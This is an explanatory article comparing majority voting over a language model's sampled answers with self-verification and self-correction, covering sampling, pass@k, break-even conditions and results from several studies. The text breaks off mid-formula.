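# Majority voting over a model's own answers as a substitute for self-verification

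## How a vote and a self-check each choose an answer

Majority voting and self-verification are two ways to get a more reliable answer from a language model by running it more than once on the same question. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the model solves the question many times from scratch and a short program returns the most common answer. In self-verification, the model judges whether an answer it has produced is correct. Both methods use extra computing when the model is run, leave the model unchanged and work without an answer key. Anyone with a fixed computing budget therefore has to decide how to divide it between making more attempts and checking them.

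### Sampling and counting

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score $u$ for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random from them. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how much the draw favours high scores. The textbook by Xiao and Zhu (2026), *Foundations of Large Language Models*, gives the formula:

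$$\Pr(y_i) = \frac{\exp(u_{y_i}/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(u_{y'}/T)}$$

If the only two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always takes the top-scoring token ("greedy" decoding), so repeated runs should give the same text, leaving a vote no differing answers to choose between. Higher temperatures produce more variety but also more bad steps. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 when it had a single attempt and 0.8 when it had 100 attempts and only one had to succeed.

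On problems that take several steps, models usually write out their working first. This working is the reasoning chain, and the result at its end is the final answer. A chain might work out that someone has nine eggs to sell at two dollars each and close with the words "The answer is 18". Only the 18 enters the vote. The procedure has three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model $m$ times at a temperature above zero, each run without sight of the others.
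2. Extract the final answer from each chain by a fixed rule. The rule in Mirzaei (2026), *Sample More, Reflect Less*, takes the contents of the last boxed expression, failing that the text after "the answer is", and failing that the last number.
3. Count how often each answer occurs and return the one with the largest count.

In symbols, with $a_i$ for the answer at the end of chain $i$ and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

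$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

"Majority" is a loose term here, because an answer can win with well under half the votes as long as it has more than any other. Ties require a separate rule, such as picking at random. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) notes that some variants save computation by drawing samples one at a time and stopping once agreement is high enough.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and tested it on four models with 40 samples per question. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% with a single greedy chain to 74.4%.

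A vote can also weight each chain by the probability the model assigns it. Wang and colleagues tried this, adjusting for chain length, and got 74.1%, no better than the plain count. The model had assigned nearly the same probability to all its chains, which they took as a sign that it could not distinguish its correct solutions from its wrong ones very well, at least by that measure.

### Three ways for a model to check itself

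In self-correction, the first kind of self-check, the model criticises and rewrites its own answer. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a loop. The model writes a draft. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and the draft, and writes feedback, which should name a concrete change and the passage to which it applies. In response to a third prompt, it writes a new version using that feedback. The loop runs for a set number of rounds or until the feedback contains a signal to stop. All earlier drafts and feedback stay in the model's context, and the last version is the output. By Mirzaei's count, three rounds take seven calls to the model: one draft, three critiques and three rewrites. The basic loop does not compare the last version with the first, so a rewrite can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

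Another approach, pointwise verification, scores each solution on its own. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) have the model generate a pool of solutions, ask it many times whether a given solution is correct, and average the yes-or-no verdicts. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a grade from 1 to 10 for its pointwise check. Xiao and Zhu describe a third score, the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct" at the start of its verdict. With any of these scores, the final step is best-of-N selection, which returns the solution $y$ with the highest score $v(x, y)$ for question $x$ among the $N$ samples.

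In pairwise verification, a model compares two solutions side by side. Singh and colleagues argue that grades awarded in isolation have no common scale, so a 7 for one solution may not mean the same as a 7 for another, whereas in a comparison the model only has to judge which is better. Their model grades both solutions from 1 to 10 in one call, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. Comparing every pair would take $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 120 for 16 solutions. They use only 16 to 48 by first giving every solution a few opponents and then matching solutions whose running scores are close, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament.

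Some methods do not fit neatly into these categories. Zhao and colleagues score solutions singly and use pairwise comparison only when several finish within 0.05 of the top score. Mirzaei shows the model all eight of its samples in one prompt and asks it to pick the best, which takes nine calls in all. Rewriting still differs from methods that only choose, because it can produce an answer that no sample contained. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, where they class self-consistency and generate-and-rank methods separately from self-correction and treat them as baselines that self-correction should beat.

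All three self-checks use only the question, the model and the model's own text. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls self-correction under this restriction "intrinsic", in contrast to correction with feedback from people, tools or other models. Unit tests for code, proof checkers and search engines add information that neither a self-check nor a vote has, so their successes are little evidence of how well self-verification works. The extreme case is an answer key. The paper points out that some early studies used the correct answer to decide when to stop rewriting, which guarantees that the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

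A second model used as a checker also counts as outside help, and its judgments can differ considerably from the solver's. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), the solver approved its own derivations roughly ten times as often as an independent checker did, with the same candidates, prompt and decision rule. It is less clear whether training counts as outside help. DeepSeek trained the model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) to find and fix flaws in its own proofs before finalising them. Such a model checks itself without help when it is used, but it has had practice that an ordinary model prompted to recheck its answer has not.

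Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write very long chains, check their work while they are still writing. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split this behaviour into "rethinks", where the model changes its approach, and "rechecks", where it goes over a result it already has. They used GPT-5 to label the steps and found that about 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. The rest may well be useful. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), local checks that ended in an explicit correction raised the share of correct steps from 64% to 84%. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sorts this checking by whether it happens before or after the model has reached an answer. Self-verification in the strict sense is a separate pass over a finished solution, with its own prompt. A vote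 among a reasoning model's chains therefore already includes a good deal of checking, and the compute used for each sample includes that checking.

### One problem, ten samples

Suppose a model solves a problem ten times and its final answers split 4, 3, 1, 1, 1. The right answer is 18, which three of the solutions reached. The model then checks each solution 20 times, and each solution's score is the share of its checks that came out "correct".

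| Final answer | Samples | Scores of the individual solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 |
| 18 (right) | 3 | 0.90, 0.75, 0.40 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.20 |

The vote returns 12, which is wrong, with an agreement rate of 40%. Best-of-ten returns the correct answer, 18, because the solution with the highest score, 0.90, ends in 18. But if the model had scored just one solution slightly higher, giving 0.95 to the only one that ends in 24, best-of-ten would have returned 24, which no vote on these ten samples could produce.

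One can also combine the two. Adding up the scores behind each answer gives 2.50 for 12 and 2.05 for 18, so 12 wins again. Averaging them gives 0.63 for 12, 0.68 for 18 and 0.80 for 24, so 24 wins. Averaging lets an answer that appears only once beat one that appears often, which probably explains why PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 22.1% when Wang and colleagues ranked answers by the average length-adjusted probability of their chains. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* drops the counts and checks the reasoning behind each distinct answer. There are five distinct answers here, and 18 can win if the reasoning for 12 fails the check.

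The measure pass@k describes what was there to find. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, and Chen and colleagues estimate it from a larger pool of $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For each problem, pass@$k$ is one minus the share of possible $k$-sample subsets that contain only wrong answers. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. With $n = 10$ samples, of which $c = 3$ are correct, pass@1 is 30%, pass@3 is 71% and pass@5 is 92%. From pass@8 onwards it is 100%, because only seven samples are wrong. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-0.3)^5$, gives 83% for five samples, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that their subset-based estimator depends on the samples being independent draws from the model for the same prompt.

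Chen and colleagues also interpret pass@k as the score of an oracle that always picks a correct sample if there is one. Pass@k is therefore an upper limit for votes, pointwise scores and pairwise tournaments, but not for rewriting, which can produce an answer outside the pool. The same ten answers show how far a vote can fall below that limit. If ties are broken at random, a three-sample vote returns the correct answer, 18, in the equivalent of 37 of the 120 possible sets of three, or 31%, while pass@3 is 71%. With all ten samples, the vote is certain to be wrong, while pass@10 is 100%. That whole difference is selection loss, which occurs when the model produces a correct answer but the vote selects a wrong one. *Which Answers Agree?* computes voting accuracy exactly from answer counts in this way, while Mirzaei approximates it with 200 random draws from a pool of 16 chains.

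### What the count assumes and what it leaves out

Voting does not involve checking the reasoning. It can substitute for a check only if, as Wang and colleagues hypothesize, correct chains, however varied, agree on their final answer more than incorrect ones do. A problem with one right answer has many possible wrong ones, so errors should be spread among them. The vote can then succeed even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time and the other 70% is spread evenly over seven wrong answers. Each wrong answer then has a 10% share, and a large enough vote will almost always return the right one, because it is more common than any single wrong answer. In the ten-sample case, the three correct chains would have won if the four that ended in 12 had reached different wrong answers. But chains from one model can share a mistake, and then their agreement is not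 evidence that the answer is correct.

A self-check that works can also identify and explain an error, which a vote cannot do. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a chain that expands $2(y+2)$ as $2y+2$. A written critique can point to that line and supply the correct $2y+4$, which the model can use to repair the solution. A vote reports only the winning answer and its share of the samples. It also gives a chain that reaches the right answer by luck the same weight as a valid derivation. In another example from Xiao and Zhu, a chain solves $2x+4=10$ by halving 10 to get 5 and then subtracting 2, which happens to give the correct value of 3. Zhao and colleagues found that showing the model competing solutions helped it locate mistakes, because errors are likely where the solutions diverge. A vote doesn't use this information because it counts only final answers.

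A vote works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. Numbers need a little normalising, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as one answer. But two good summaries of an article, or two working programs for the same task, may have almost no lines in common, and exact matching then misses that they agree, as *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) observes. One partial remedy is to look for phrases that several responses share and count the responses containing each, as *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) did for HotpotQA, a set of questions with free-form answers. Another, called Universal Self-Consistency, is to show the model all its responses and ask which is the most consistent with the rest. This extends voting to open-ended text, but the choice then depends on the model's judgement of its own output, as it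 does in a self-check.

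## The case for voting instead of self-critique

Majority voting uses each extra call to the model for a fresh attempt at the question, which can be right where earlier attempts were wrong. A critique starts from the answer it is supposed to judge. Whatever misled the model the first time is still in the working it rereads, and a request to find faults can also push it off a correct answer. Huang and colleagues add that a good initial prompt should already draw out the model's best answer, so a feedback prompt contributes nothing new about the question and may bias the model away from that answer. Voting also limits the effect of a bad call. One bad sample in ten is only one vote, whereas a bad rewrite at the end of a self-correction loop becomes the output.

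### The break-even condition

Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability $a$. A round of self-correction spoils a correct answer with probability $c$ and repairs a wrong one with probability $r$. Afterwards, the correct answers are those that survived plus those the model repaired:

$$a' = a(1-c) + (1-a)r$$

The change in accuracy is therefore

$$a' - a = (1-a)r - ac$$

Self-correction helps only when $(1-a)r > ac$, or $r/c > a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's initial accuracy, $r$ is the fraction of wrong answers it repairs, and $c$ is the fraction of correct answers it spoils. At 50% accuracy, the repair rate only has to exceed the spoil rate. At 75% it has to be more than three times the spoil rate, at 90% more than nine times, and at 95.5% more than 21 times. A more accurate model has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, so self-correction gets harder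 to justify unless the model also gets better at judging its own work.

If the repair rate $r$ and the spoil rate $c$ stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards $r/(r+c)$. Self-correction therefore raises accuracy if the model starts below that level and lowers it if the model starts above. With a repair rate of 20% and a spoil rate of 5%, the level is 80%.

This condition compares self-correction with keeping the first answer, which is a weak baseline. A critique and a rewrite take two more calls, and using those calls to draw two more samples would probably have raised accuracy too. The condition also applies only to rewriting, because a check that scores samples and selects one cannot make the answers themselves worse.

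### Self-correction without the answer key

The best-known evidence against self-critique comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. Some earlier studies had reported large gains, but those gains relied on the answer key, which sets $c$ to zero in the condition above and makes any repair a gain. Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains, then removed the key. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds, using a total of three calls after the first round and five after the second. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA.

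| Model and benchmark | First answer | Rewriting with the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

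Without the answer key, no entry improved on the first answer. A strong model has little room to improve, as GPT-4's result on GSM8K shows. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 questions right at the first attempt. Even if it had corrected all nine errors, changing nine of the 191 right answers (4.7%) to wrong ones would have cancelled the gain. After one round of self-critique it had 183 right, and after two it had 178.

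GPT-3.5's drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA means that it replaced at least half of its correct answers with wrong ones in one round of review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, so a prompt that hints at a mistake leads the model to choose one of them. The prompt asked the model to review its previous answer and "find problems", which implies that there are some. In one GSM8K example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man spends $75 on yogurt in 30 days, then said on review that it had made a mistake and changed its answer to a wrong one.

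More neutral feedback prompts reduced the damage but did not improve accuracy. With the best of three prompts, GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.0% on GSM8K, compared with 91.5% for its first answers. That is a difference of one question in 200, which is better described as no benefit than as harm. Llama-2, a weaker open model, fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0% after one round, depending heavily on the prompt.

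A flaw in the first prompt can also make self-correction look good. *Self-Refine* included a task that required the model to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt for this task did not clearly state that all of them were required, and the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt and got 81.8% coverage from a single call, compared with 67.0% for the original seven-call procedure. Adding self-correction to the improved prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

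Their explanation is that the models could not tell whether their reasoning was correct. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, measured this by asking GPT-4 for a one-word verdict on its own answers. On GSM8K it approved 99.2% of its correct answers but caught only 15.6% of its wrong ones. The overall figures imply that about 7% of its GSM8K answers were wrong, so repairing every error it caught would have raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point. It caught 46.1% of its wrong answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 6% on CommonSenseQA and 2.9% on HotpotQA. A one-word verdict is a weak check, but writing out the reasoning first barely helped in a small side test. GPT-4's accuracy as a judge rose from 78.75% to 79.375%, or one more correct verdict out of 160.

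### Debate between copies of a model

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again, which combines several samples with some criticism. Huang and colleagues compared debate with voting at an equal number of responses, using three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test set. A single answer scored 76.7%, and a vote of three scored 82.5%. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, after a second round of debate, the scores were 83.0% for debate and 88.2% for voting. Matching the number of responses favours debate, because it ignores the extra computation each copy uses to read the others' answers.

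This comparison tests debate between copies of one model, not a model's critique of its own answer, although people often cite it as evidence against self-correction in general. The single-model experiments did not compare self-correction with a vote that used the same amount of compute. But self-correction did no better than a single answer in those experiments, so a vote would only have had to beat a single answer to outperform self-correction.

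Voting over three answers gained 5.8 points over a single answer, which scored 76.7%. To match that gain with the same compute, a critique and rewrite would have to repair 25% of wrong answers if it never spoiled a correct one, or 41% if it spoiled 5% of correct ones.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* extended the budget comparison to seven strategies, including voting, and counted both calls and tokens. The tests used 100 sampled questions from each of five benchmarks. In the main comparison, voting used 20 samples, and debate used six copies of the model over three rounds, or 18 calls. Reflexion, in which the model writes a reflection on a failed attempt before trying again, used ten attempts and nine reflections. Voting did best on four benchmarks and was roughly level on HotpotQA, while Reflexion was consistently the worst of the three. When Reflexion used an answer key to decide when to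 stop, it beat voting by a large margin, the same pattern Huang and colleagues had found.

The paper traces debate's weakness to a loss of diversity. The first round of a six-way debate produces six independent answers, so debate and voting have identical results at that point. They can differ from the second round on, when each copy's answer starts to depend on what the others wrote. Wang, Jain and colleagues measured the diversity of answers by their entropy, which is zero when all answers agree and rises as they vary more. Entropy fell with every round of debate, but not as independent samples accumulated. Copies that had avoided a popular mistake can therefore adopt it during debate, which increases agreement in the final count without adding evidence.

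Progressive hints, which feeds the model's earlier answers back to it as hints, did worst of the other strategies. This fits the same explanation. Two others ask the model to plan or break up the question before solving it, and they also mostly did worse than ordinary voting. One of them did better on HotpotQA when combined with a vote, but that supports changing the prompt while still using voting.

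Tree-of-thoughts is a more serious exception. The model proposes partial solutions, judges them and pursues the promising ones. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, this beat voting by a wide margin with GPT-4, though it took a lot of computation, and did worse than voting with GPT-3.5. Replacing GPT-4's judgements with random choices made accuracy drop steeply, so the judgements clearly mattered. But the puzzle suits self-checking unusually well, because checking whether a line comes to 24 takes only arithmetic.

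*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated the effect of reading other answers from the effect of revising. The experiments used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ran teams of ten copies of a model for three rounds. In one condition the copies debated, and in another each copy revised its own answer alone. Both conditions ended in a vote. The benchmarks were GSM-Hard, which puts larger and less common numbers into GSM8K problems, and a set of difficult university-level multiple-choice questions that the paper calls MMLU-Hard.

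Isolated self-correction scored higher than debate in all six pairings of model and benchmark, by 1.7 to 27.6 points, though the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B were too small to be conclusive. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, 83.5% of the copies of Qwen2.5-7B agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after working alone, but the debating teams were right less often. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% on GSM-Hard when the copies read each other's work on the problem, and 63.2% in a control where they read reasoning about unrelated problems instead.

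The worst case was Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard. After reading the other copies' responses, copies with a correct answer switched to a wrong one 70.0% of the time, and copies with a wrong answer corrected it 10.7% of the time. At those rates, the formula $r/(r+c)$ predicts that accuracy will settle at 13%. The measured accuracy of individual copies after the last round was 14.4%. A vote on the first-round answers would have scored 27.7%, while the vote after debate scored 20.7%.

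### Newer results that favour self-correction

The same experiment also provides some of the better evidence for self-correction. Under isolated revision, Ministral's team accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 27.7% to 48.3%. Qwen2.5-7B's ten first-round answers included a correct one on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote among them could have scored higher. After two rounds of revision the vote scored 61.0%, so revising had produced correct answers that were not in the original samples.

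It is less clear that self-criticism caused the gain. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited the first answers to four lines of working. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 25.6% to 43.5% on GSM-Hard when it was given more room and told to double-check. On MMLU-Hard, it matched the self-correcting team at 66.7% with a tenth of the tokens. Copies that read irrelevant reasoning also improved about as much as those that only revised. Much of the gain therefore probably came from a second attempt with more room for working. The revising teams also made 30 calls per problem, compared with ten for the first-round vote, and Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test a vote of 30. But tripling the votes would probably not have closed a gap of over 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

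Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reported broader gains. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, tests 11 correction methods on seven datasets. Some of the methods use search tools or extra training. Among those that use only the model itself, the results evidently depend heavily on the method. Self-Refine raised average accuracy across nine models by 5.3 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on MATH. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions about its answer, answers them separately and then revises, added 5.8 and 4.2. The simple "find problems" prompt from Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiments still did little for math, changing GSM8K by +0.5 and MATH by −0.2, and it lowered CommonSenseQA by 3.7. Reflexion without tools lowered GSM8K accuracy by 18.8 points.

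CorrectBench also gives repair and spoil rates for Chain-of-Verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can be used to check the break-even condition. In this table, the break-even column is $r/(r+c)$, calculated from those rates, and all figures except the gain are percentages.

| Benchmark | First-answer accuracy | Repair rate | Spoil rate | Break-even accuracy | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
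| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.3 | 31.6 | 8.1 | 79.6 | 10.9 |
| AQUA (algebra word problems) | 81.3 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 81.8 | 1.6 |
| HotpotQA | 88.3 | 52.1 | 6.7 | 88.6 | 0.2 |

The gain was large where the model started far below break-even and almost zero where it started close to break-even. Of the three datasets, HotpotQA had the best repair rate and the smallest gain.

There are two reasons to discount the main gains reported in CorrectBench. First, the baseline may be too low. Average first-answer accuracy on GPQA was 18.6%, although guessing on a four-option test should give 25%, so some of the 19 to 22 points that the better methods added there may come from fixing badly formatted answers. The Self-Refine runs also began with nine worked examples, while the baseline prompt had none. On GSM8K, asking the models to think step by step gained 5.5 points, as much as Self-Refine, though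 it lowered accuracy on MATH. Second, CorrectBench did not include a voting baseline. Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy on a MATH sample from 68.5% to 75.0%, but it used about two and a half times as many tokens as a plain answer, and voting over two or three plain answers might have done as well.

The benefit of self-correction also depends heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found the largest gains on SAT puzzles, which ask for true-or-false settings that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed none of its correct solutions to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the same model corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of all questions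 but changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%, a small net loss. The study did not test voting, which might have done poorly on SAT because a formula can have many valid solutions, and the votes for correct answers could be split among them.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) is the most direct challenge to voting. It compares independent chains with a sequence in which each step builds on and corrects the previous ones, giving five open models the same number of tokens for each method. The sequential method scored higher in 43 of 45 settings. Its largest lead was with Qwen3-235B on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where six steps scored 76.7% and six independent chains scored 30.0%. The sequential method also used a vote over its steps, weighted by the model's confidence, but an unweighted majority vote over the same steps scored 76.7% too.

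That lead probably overstates the value of refinement. Each chain or step had at most 4,096 tokens, which is short for a competition problem. An independent chain that is cut off before it reaches an answer adds nothing to the vote, whereas the next step in a sequence can continue the unfinished work. On the 2024 AIME, voting with Qwen3-235B scored 43.3% with three chains and 40.0% with either six or nine, as one would expect if the problem were truncation rather than disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, the gap was only about one to three points for Kimi-K2, another of the models. The result still shows that independent samples are a poor use of a token budget when each is too short to finish the problem.

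### What carries over to reasoning models

Reasoning models already check their work before they answer, which leaves fewer errors for a separate critique to catch. The finding that such a critique adds little has held up fairly well on these models. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their experiment with Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, on 100 questions per benchmark. A majority vote over ten answers scored 73.0% on GSM-Hard and 86.0% on MMLU-Hard. After two rounds of self-correction, the vote scored 73.6% and 87.0%, differences of about one question. With Gemini 3 Pro, Stav and colleagues found gains of 1.1 to 1.4 points on BBEH and three points on SAT, from 97% to 100%.

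The large drops in accuracy reported in 2023 have appeared less consistently in later models. Tie and colleagues tried the "find problems" prompt on DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model because its training drew on one. Accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, from 95.1% to 95.4%, but fell from 83.4% to 73.7% on CommonSenseQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Stav and colleagues found that it corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 9.3%, losing more than a quarter of the answers it had right. Evidently, a strong reasoning model can still abandon correct answers when the questions are hard to check.

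The evidence on debate is mixed. After debating, the thinking version of Qwen3-8B scored 72.0% on GSM-Hard, slightly below its majority vote over ten answers, but 90.0% on MMLU-Hard, four points above the vote. Its answers lost even more diversity than those of ordinary models, with about 98% of copies agreeing by the last round. Convergence can therefore accompany higher accuracy when the copies converge on the right answer.

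So far, voting's advantage over sequential attempts at equal budgets has not carried over to reasoning models. In Sharma and Chopra's tests, sequential attempts beat voting in 16 of the 18 settings for the two GPT-OSS models, which are reasoning models, although the short token limit is especially severe for models that write long chains of reasoning. The full ranking in *Reasoning in Token Economies* predates reasoning models. CorrectBench tests the widest range of newer critique methods but does not compare them with voting, so it cannot update that ranking.

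## The case for having the model check its answers

Self-critique gave its worst results when the model rewrote its solutions. A check that only selects among finished solutions avoids this problem because it leaves them unchanged. It also ignores how often an answer occurs, so it can select a correct solution that appeared once in 200 attempts. With enough samples, a vote settles on the model's most common answer, and if that answer is wrong, drawing more samples does not help. Checking also works for programs, proofs and essays, which may have no final answer to count.

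### Two hundred solutions, fifty checks each

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Zhao and colleagues. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024 without a reasoning model's special training, write and check its own solutions without tools or an answer key. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the question 200 times, at a temperature of 1.5.
2. It checks each solution 50 times. In each check it rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks through the result for errors, and gives a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer. The solution's score is the share of favourable verdicts.
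3. The highest score wins, unless the top three solutions are within five percentage points of one another and disagree on the answer. The model then compares those three in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the solution that wins the most pairings becomes the output.

The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. LiveBench Math is mostly competition problems, and LiveBench Reasoning is mostly logic and spatial puzzles.

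| Benchmark (questions) | One answer | Vote of 200 | Vote of 1,000 | Checks, no tie-breaks | Checks with tie-breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 120 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 73 | 94 | 97 |

Each result comes from a single run, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. The LiveBench Reasoning result is the most convincing, since a lead of 22 questions in 140 is unlikely to be luck. The AIME score doubled, but the gain was only four problems. On MATH, the checks beat the vote only because of the tie-breaks. The top three solutions had an average score of nearly 90%, so the individual verdicts were too favorable to separate them.

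The advantage also depended on the model and the task. When the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash both generated and checked the answers, checking beat voting by two problems on AIME but tied with it on LiveBench Reasoning, at 84 each. On the olympiad part of LiveBench Math, checking scored 22.7% and voting 25.0%. Each of those questions gives a proof with gaps and a list of formulas, and the answer is the order in which the formulas fill the gaps. Such an answer is hard to restate as a theorem.

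Problem 11 from the AIME shows what a check can do at its best. It asks how many triples of non-negative integers $(a, b, c)$ add up to 300 and also satisfy $ab(a+b)+bc(b+c)+ca(c+a)=6{,}000{,}000$. Gemini's 200 solutions produced 15 different answers, and these are the six with the highest scores:

| Final answer | Solutions | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 601 (right) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
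| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 124 | 0.36 |

A vote returns the answer 1 by a huge margin. The two conditions together reduce to $(100-a)(100-b)(100-c)=0$, so at least one number must be 100 and the other two must add up to 200. That gives 201 triples for each of three positions, less two because the count includes (100, 100, 100) three times, for a total of 601. The answer 1 probably comes from finding (100, 100, 100) and stopping there. Checking should be easier than solving on this kind of problem, because finding all 601 triples takes some insight, while refuting the answer 1 takes only one more example, such as (0, 100, 200).

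This example is also hand-picked, and it depended partly on luck. If the model solves this problem once in 200 attempts on average, a fresh pool of 200 would contain no correct solution 37% of the time. Over the whole exam, the pools contained a correct solution for 11 of the 15 problems. Checking selected a correct solution for eight of those 11, while voting did so for four.

### Why a larger pool made the checks more accurate

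Zhao and colleagues found that checking became more accurate as the pool of solutions grew, even though every extra wrong solution is another chance for the model to give a high score by mistake. They varied the size of the pool while keeping the number of checks at 50 per solution. They counted only questions for which the pool contained a correct solution, and left out those that a majority vote over 200 solutions already got right.

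They attribute this to differences in quality among correct solutions. Some correct solutions skip a step or contain a slip that does not affect the result, and a checker may mark them down for it. Best-of-N selection needs only one correct solution to outscore all the wrong ones, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clear and complete. If one correct solution in five is clear enough to pass nearly every check, a pool with two correct solutions has a 36% chance of containing a clear one, and a pool with 20 correct solutions has a 99% chance.

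This fails if persuasive wrong solutions become a problem faster than clear correct ones appear, which can happen. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) cites earlier work in which false approvals limited the gains from further sampling. The AIME part of the finding also rests on at most seven questions, after excluding those the vote got right.

### What the checks cost

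Writing 200 solutions and checking each 50 times takes 10,200 calls. The actual number is higher because each check is a conversation with several prompts, and a three-way tie-break adds 300 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues estimate that one check produces about 13,000 tokens, so checking takes 130 million tokens per question, or about $650 at the prices of the time. They reduced this to about $200 on the larger benchmarks by first checking each solution ten times and dropping the weak solutions.

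Using Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker cut the cost to $12, reportedly about the same as a 500-sample vote. This version solved seven AIME problems and 84 LiveBench Reasoning questions, still well ahead of voting. But it scored 119 on LiveBench Math, about the same as voting, and 456 on MATH, slightly lower than voting. At that price, the case for checking depends on AIME and LiveBench Reasoning, where voting did worst.

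One reply to the objection about cost is that spending the money on more votes would not have improved accuracy. On AIME, a vote of 10,000 samples was no more accurate than a vote of 50. This is a good reply for someone who has already drawn 50 samples and has budget left. It does not settle how to spend a total of 50 or 100 calls, because extra votes may still help at that scale.

### How strong a check has to be to overrule a vote

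Vote counts are evidence too, so a check should overrule them only when it provides stronger evidence. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* expresses this as a condition. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that an answer with $v$ votes is correct, and let $\rho(v) = p(v)/(1-p(v))$ be the corresponding odds. The likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ of a favourable verdict is the chance that a correct answer receives one divided by the chance that a wrong answer does. Choosing an answer with $v_c$ votes over a majority answer with $v_m$ votes then requires

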